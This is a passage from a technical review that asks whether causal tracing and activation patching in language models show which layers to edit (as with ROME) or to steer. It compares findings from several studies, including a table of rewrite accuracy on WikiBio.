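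Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and windows of ten layers, and when they used the effect at the last subject token instead of the largest effect over all tokens. The effect of setting MLP outputs to zero in the clean run didn't predict edit success either, so the result isn't specific to denoising. The finding also held for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, where R² was 0.927 with layer alone as the predictor and 0.929 with layer and causal effect together.

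These checks make a strong relationship very unlikely, but they could miss a weak one. The regressions have no term for each fact, so facts that are hard to edit at every layer add noise that could hide a modest advantage to editing at the tracing peak. The paraphrases also begin with unrelated text, which probably adds more noise. The rewrite score results suggest that editing works at almost any layer, not that the profile picks the wrong one.

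### Why edits work away from the peak

Hase and colleagues explain this by suggesting that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream, as in the six-layer example. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

They also raise the objection that it should matter where information enters the stream, because later layers depend on receiving the right input and swapping a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage. However, ROME keeps the layers in place and searches for an output that works at the chosen layer, given everything the later layers do, so it can succeed even if the layers aren't interchangeable.

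Hochman and colleagues found that recalling a fact usually takes several layers in sequence. They suggest that an edit works if it changes any necessary step, whether or not the model stores the fact there. In the earlier example, layer 1 produces a code and layer 2 uses it to look up a fact. We could edit layer 1 to give the Space Needle the Eiffel Tower's code, and layer 2 would then retrieve "Paris" without any change to the weights that store locations.

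Such an edit would also change other facts about the Space Needle, such as its height and its architect. Hase and colleagues measured a similar side effect by having GPT-J describe each subject before the edit, then testing how improbable those descriptions became afterwards. Edits in later layers generally did less of this damage. This fits the idea that early edits can change the model's representation of the whole subject, but it doesn't show that they work by changing the subject's identity.

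The two explanations differ on where edits should work. If edits worked only at necessary steps, they should fail at layers that aren't needed for recall. In GPT-J, ROME worked at nearly every tested layer, including layer 25 of 28. Hochman and colleagues found that the models they studied usually finish processing the subject much earlier than that. If GPT-J is similar, the late edits must be overriding a fact that the model has already retrieved. Some early-layer edits may still work because they change a necessary step.

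### Optimal edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that if an edit at some location succeeds, the behavior is localized there. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had used probes to find the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguish true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model more truthful, and Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than editing 16 random heads. On its own, this result looks like good evidence that the 16 heads are special.

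They then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find, a small change to the chosen heads, trained to make the model prefer true answers over false ones. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as applying the same training across the model's attention layers, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these matched the full training, although none of the five had high probe accuracy.

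Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit by itself is little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour. Their experiment concerns attention heads and probes, and truthfulness may be easier to change from many places than a single fact. But the same problem applies to ROME because it also optimises the vector it inserts. To support a claim about location, a researcher would need to show that equally well optimised edits fail at other locations.

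The selected heads had a clear advantage only with the weaker edit, but the results for GPT-J don't suggest that tracing is more informative for weaker editing methods in general. With fine-tuning under a limit on how far each weight could move, the tracing effect still added only 0.002 to R² in the standard task.

### Later comparisons of tracing and editing

More recent work also finds that a good layer for editing isn't necessarily the one with the largest tracing effect. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models and asked whether one fixed layer could serve a whole dataset. In most cases it came close to using the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on a dataset called WikiBio, for which they also report the accuracy at layers chosen by causal tracing:

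| Rewrite accuracy on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Best fixed layer | 0.826 | 0.854 |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.682 |

The first two rows have an advantage because Datta and colleagues chose those layers using results on the test facts. But trial edits on a separate set of facts usually led to good layers too. A simple alternative to tracing may therefore be to edit a sample of facts at each layer and keep the layer that works best.

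The tracing peak can also change with the wording of a prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 16, 12 and 20 with three phrasings, and the Space Needle's to layers 18 and 14 with two. These are only two facts, but in both cases the peak moved too much to identify a single layer for an edit that has to work for all phrasings.

Other evidence suggests that tracing can be useful. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across groups of layers, the rank correlation between tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effects had declined. The study compares whole curves, as Meng and colleagues did, so even the 0.98 doesn't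 show that tracing can find the best layer for an individual fact. The study chose its editing layers by testing them directly.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small advantage for tracing in Gemma3. Editing the layers that tracing selected succeeded in 95.2% of cases, compared with 94.8% for the last three layers. The traced layers also did better on a finer test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%), but worse on a finer test of side effects (17.4% against 19.8%). The last three layers are a weak baseline, since the question is usually which of the early or middle layers to edit.

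Some editing methods still rely on the tracing peak. *Moir* (2026) edits the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each model. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so following the peak would mean editing quite different layers in the base and instruction-tuned versions. Trial edits at both depths would show whether the choice of layers matters.

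### Patching peaks and steering layers

The profile might be a better guide to steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors on 12 tasks and six models. Function vectors make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Each vector is the average activation at the last token of prompts with 15 worked examples, minus the average for prompts without examples.

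For the patching experiment, Nadaf compared runs steered with a vector from the right prompt template with runs steered with one from the wrong template. He patched the residual stream between them one layer at a time and measured how far accuracy recovered. He reports that the layers with the highest recovery "overlap substantially" with the best layers for steering:

| Model | Layers of the overlap |
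|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 12 to 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24 to 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 to 36 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 to 22 |

Other results in the same paper conflict with this. Its abstract gives the best steering layers as 2 to 8. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the best layer averaged 5.2 for naming capitals and 13.8 for forming past tenses, both far below the range of 24 to 32 in the table. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its claim of a match is weak evidence that patching peaks identify good steering layers.

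The experiment's design may also affect where the patching peak falls. If the two runs read the same prompt and differ only in the added vector, their activations are identical before the layer where the vector enters. Patching an earlier layer changes nothing, while patching a later one carries over the effect of the correct vector. Recovery could therefore peak well after the best layer for steering. A better test would patch between ordinary runs with and without worked examples, then compare the peak for each task with the layer where steering works best.
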